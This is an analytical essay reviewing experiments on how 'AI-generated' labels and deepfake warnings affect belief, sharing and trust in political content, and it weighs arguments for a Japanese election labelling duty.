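In April 2025, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, showed 1,354 people in the United States and the EU 24 posts each, mixing true and false claims with real and AI-made images. People correctly rejected false claims with AI images 82.1 percent of the time without a label, and 84.9 percent of the time when the words "AI-Generated" appeared in the corner. That is 28 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 judgements, a reduction of roughly a sixth. This is a worthwhile gain from one line of text, but most people who would have believed a false claim without the label still believed it with the label.

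The effect was larger in Germany. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, showed 877 Instagram users twelve posts, mostly political, and asked whether the events in the pictures had taken place. The label "AI-generated" reduced the ratings of AI images by 0.27 standard deviations. Part of the difference may come from the question, since viewers can easily accept that a picture doesn't show a real event and still half believe the claim it illustrates. In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues likewise found that labels reduced the credibility of the image more than belief in the claim.

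Stronger wording has produced mixed results. In the first American experiment, the word "Manipulated" reduced belief by 0.27 standard deviations, about twice as much as "AI-Generated". In the second, a label that mentioned AI and warned that the image could mislead people reduced belief by 0.34. The German study found no difference between "AI-generated" and "Misleading", but the small print under "Misleading" also mentioned AI, so the study can't show the effect of "Misleading" alone.

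The wording of a label matters more for platforms than for distributors, since candidates are unlikely to describe their own videos as misleading. A platform could label a video misleading, but it would first have to judge the content.

A label may not stop a fake from spreading either. In both American experiments, the label "AI-Generated" had no clear effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on the post, though neither experiment measured what people actually did. People share things for many reasons besides believing them, and someone who finds a labelled clip funny may still pass on a copy without the label.

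The University of Tokyo's *Study of the Spread of False Information and Cognitive Characteristics in the Age of Generative AI* (2026), carried out under a ministry programme, tested 5,443 people in Japan, the United States, Germany, France and India. It compared a strong warning message with a modest label on videos, and measured how accurate people thought the videos were and how unsure they felt. The researchers concluded that the modest AI labels now in general use do little to make people more alert, and may not be enough to keep them from accepting false information. This agrees with the American and European results. The researchers recommended, alongside technical measures, teaching people about their own biases. They reported in March 2026, before parliament passed the labelling duty, and there seems to be no experiment yet on Article 142-5 itself or on how labels affect Japanese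 voters' choices.

### Fakes that people know are fake

Viewers who notice a warning and believe it may still be influenced by the video. Clark and Lewandowsky tested this in three experiments, using videos they made themselves (*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, 2026). In two experiments, with 450 Americans in total, a fictional local official appeared to admit taking a bribe. In the third, with 223 people in the UK, a vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake". The table shows how many people judged the person guilty and gave the video as a reason.

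| Experiment | Deepfake without a warning | Deepfake with the warning | Confession drowned out by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2022 | Not tested | 53.3% | 12.0% |
| US, 2023 | 86.5% | 47.1% | 10.4% |
| UK, 2024 | 87.5% | 56.0% | Not tested |

The warning helped, but about half the people who read it still relied on the video. Some of them may not have believed the warning. But even among those who accepted that the video was fake, 45 to 54 percent used it as evidence of guilt.

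These percentages shouldn't be taken too literally, because only 34 to 75 people in each experiment saw the deepfake with this warning, and the whole story was invented. A participant who hears that a fictional official appears in a fake video may play along, as people do when they judge a character in a film. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. With a real candidate, voters have other information and loyalties, which could make the fake less or more influential.

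Spearing and colleagues found a similar result with much larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake of a witness who named a local politician as the driver. A warning that the content was "likely to be false" reduced ratings of the politician's guilt, and accounted for about 13 percent of the variation in ratings in one experiment and 6 percent in the other. Warned viewers still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had convictions for fraud. The warning and this information together removed only about half of the video's effect.

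The researchers suggest that people want a complete account of what happened, so if a warning rules out the only suspect without naming another, they keep relying on the fake. If so, a candidate targeted by a fake bribe video would have reason to explain where they really were that evening, as well as point out that AI made the video.

Deepfakes also seem to reduce support for the candidates they target, even among viewers who suspect a fake. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, describes a study in *Communication Research* that found this effect and found that fact-checks did not fully reverse it.

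False warnings have a similar partial effect. In the 2023 experiment, Clark and Lewandowsky showed some people the real recording of the actor's confession and told them it was a deepfake. The share who judged the official guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A campaign that falsely labels an embarrassing but genuine clip as AI-made could therefore convince some viewers.

### Messages that persuade without evidence

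A label can make an image or video less persuasive when it serves as evidence, such as footage of a bribe. The label has less effect on a video that persuades by argument. For example, voters who watch an AI double read out a party's real manifesto can still judge the policies for themselves.

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether labels change how persuasive written messages are. In July 2024 they gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument for one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. On average, the messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Compared with no label, the AI label changed this increase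 by about 0.1 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6 percent believed it.

The result may partly depend on the label flatteringly describing the AI as an expert. A label that said only "AI-generated" might have put more people off. Few people had firm views on the policies, too, whereas voters usually know which party they prefer. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a survey experiment with a nationally representative sample of UK adults, did find that a label made texts seem less accurate, but with only limited effects beyond that. The results did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts.

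Japan doesn't require labels on AI-written text, so these studies are only indirect evidence about the rule. But they suggest that a label will make little difference to how persuasive a campaign video is if the video argues well and shows nothing false.

### True content and honest candidates

Labels are a less useful tool against falsehoods because they also reduce belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Labels on AI images reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

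Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the same for true claims with AI images. Overall, labels made their participants slightly worse at telling true posts from false ones. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, on a measure where zero means guessing. In a study of science communication with 433 readers, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that an AI label made correct texts less credible and false ones more credible. That may be peculiar to science texts, since labels reduced belief in false claims in the image studies.

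Viewers are right to discount an AI picture as proof that something happened. A voter who sees a labelled reconstruction of a meeting should want other evidence that the meeting took place, but would be wrong to conclude from the label alone that it didn't.

Labels can also hurt candidates whose ads carry them. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes an experiment by New York University's Center on Technology Policy, in which about 1,000 people watched ads for fictional candidates. Viewers reacted badly to AI disclaimers. Scott Brennen, whose team ran the study, said in Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024): "We saw AI labels hurt candidates that use generative AI."

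The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants found that a disclaimer made viewers more distrustful even when the ad contained no AI, according to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*. The association's members make political ads and probably prefer fewer disclaimers, but the finding is consistent with the university study.

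Some voters dislike AI in campaigns and want to hold it against a candidate, and a label lets them. This becomes unfair when only some candidates label their AI content. Suppose two candidates for mayor both use AI to generate a cheerful street scene, and only one labels it. The one who labels it loses some trust, while the other loses nothing and faces no fine. *Drowning in AI Slop* reviews studies suggesting that labelled posts may also attract less engagement, although the American experiments found little effect. If labelled posts do attract less engagement, people who earn money from views have another reason to leave the label off.

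### What viewers can infer from a missing label

Suppose voters see 100 realistic election clips, of which 20 are AI-made. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| | Nobody labels | 30% of AI clips labelled | 90% of AI clips labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI clips with a label | 0 | 6 | 18 |
| AI clips without a label | 20 | 14 | 2 |
| All clips without a label | 100 | 94 | 82 |
| AI share of unlabelled clips | 20% | 15% | 2% |

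If 20 percent of clips are AI-made and 30 percent of those are labelled, about 15 percent of unlabelled clips are still AI-made, so a missing label is very weak evidence that a clip is real. If 90 percent were labelled, a viewer could reasonably take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real. The American figures on political ads are much closer to 30 percent than to 90 percent.

The result also depends on how common AI clips are. If AI made 60 of the 100 clips and distributors labelled 30 percent of those 60, about half of the unlabelled clips (42 of 82) would be AI-made.

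High compliance is less reassuring if the people who don't comply are the ones who want to deceive. Suppose 20 of 100 clips are AI-made, and all are labelled except 5 from people who want to deceive. Only about 6 percent of the 85 unlabelled clips are then AI-made, but all five of those are deliberate deceptions. Voters who had learned to trust unlabelled clips would be less prepared for them.

Experiments suggest that people draw this kind of inference, but only weakly. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed each person in their label groups six AI images and labelled only three of them. People in these groups rated the unlabelled images, including real photographs, as more authentic by 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth the size of the label's direct effect. The rise was clear for real photographs but smaller for unlabelled AI images, where it could have been due to chance.

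A rise of this size is reasonable. Half of the twelve images were AI-made, but only three of the nine unlabelled ones were, so people were right, on average, to trust those nine a little more. The study is therefore weak evidence that labels make unlabelled fakes more convincing. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, which had a much larger sample, also found that labelling only some content made the rest seem more authentic.

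Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that when AI images carried labels, people became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. True and false claims were equally common among the posts with real photographs, so people had no good reason to trust those posts more. They may have assumed that the platform had checked everything, or worried so much about AI that they forgot about older forms of deception. An earlier study of news headlines, which Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite, found no such effect, so the effect may be specific to pictures.

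This matters in Japan because the labelling duty doesn't cover older tricks, such as interviews edited by hand and old photographs with false captions. If voters come to read a missing AI label as a sign of honesty, they will find this material more believable. Explaining the rule to voters may not fully prevent this. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* summarises research on warnings about disputed content, in which unmarked items still gained credibility after researchers explained the labelling to participants.

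### How supporters of labels reply

Supporters of labels can accept most of these results and still defend the rule, because they also expect benefits that don't depend on how labels affect what the average viewer believes.

One argument for labels is that they help fact-checkers and journalists. Finding out where an unlabelled clip came from can take hours, so a label leaves more time to check the clip's message. Anyone who traced an unlabelled copy of the fake street interviews back to the original in early 2026, while it was still online, would have found the AI notice there. Researchers who tracked AI ads in the American midterms found some of them by searching for disclaimers. This is modest support for labelling, because the makers of the clips that fact-checkers most need help with hide their use of AI. None of the experiments measured how much time labels save.

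Supporters also argue that a rule sets a norm for honest campaigns, even without a fine. There is some evidence that professionals already consider disclosure more ethical. According to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, 20 percent of surveyed American political consultants working for Republicans thought it ethical to make an ad entirely with AI and not disclose it, while 68 percent accepted one with disclosure. Among Democratic consultants, the figures were 11 and 56 percent. Viewers want labels too. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7 percent of the people who had seen the labels would like them on real platforms.

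*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), which collected material from candidates' pages, reports that campaigns are using AI more and that some of this use is not disclosed. Consultants may sincerely approve of labels and still leave them off when they expect a label to lose votes. A labelling norm would have a better chance in Japan if the main parties all followed it from the start, because no candidate would then be the only one risking votes by labelling.

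The remaining argument for the duty is that it gives people a clear ground for complaint. A candidate who objects to a fake crowd has to prove only that AI made a realistic picture and that no label appeared, not that the picture harmed anyone or that its message was false. New York's Democrats, for example, could complain about the unlabelled Hochul and Mamdani ad because state law required a disclosure. That case was easy because the conversation was obviously artificial. With a convincing picture of a crowd, the candidate would still have to show that AI made it, and the distributor may be the only person who knows.
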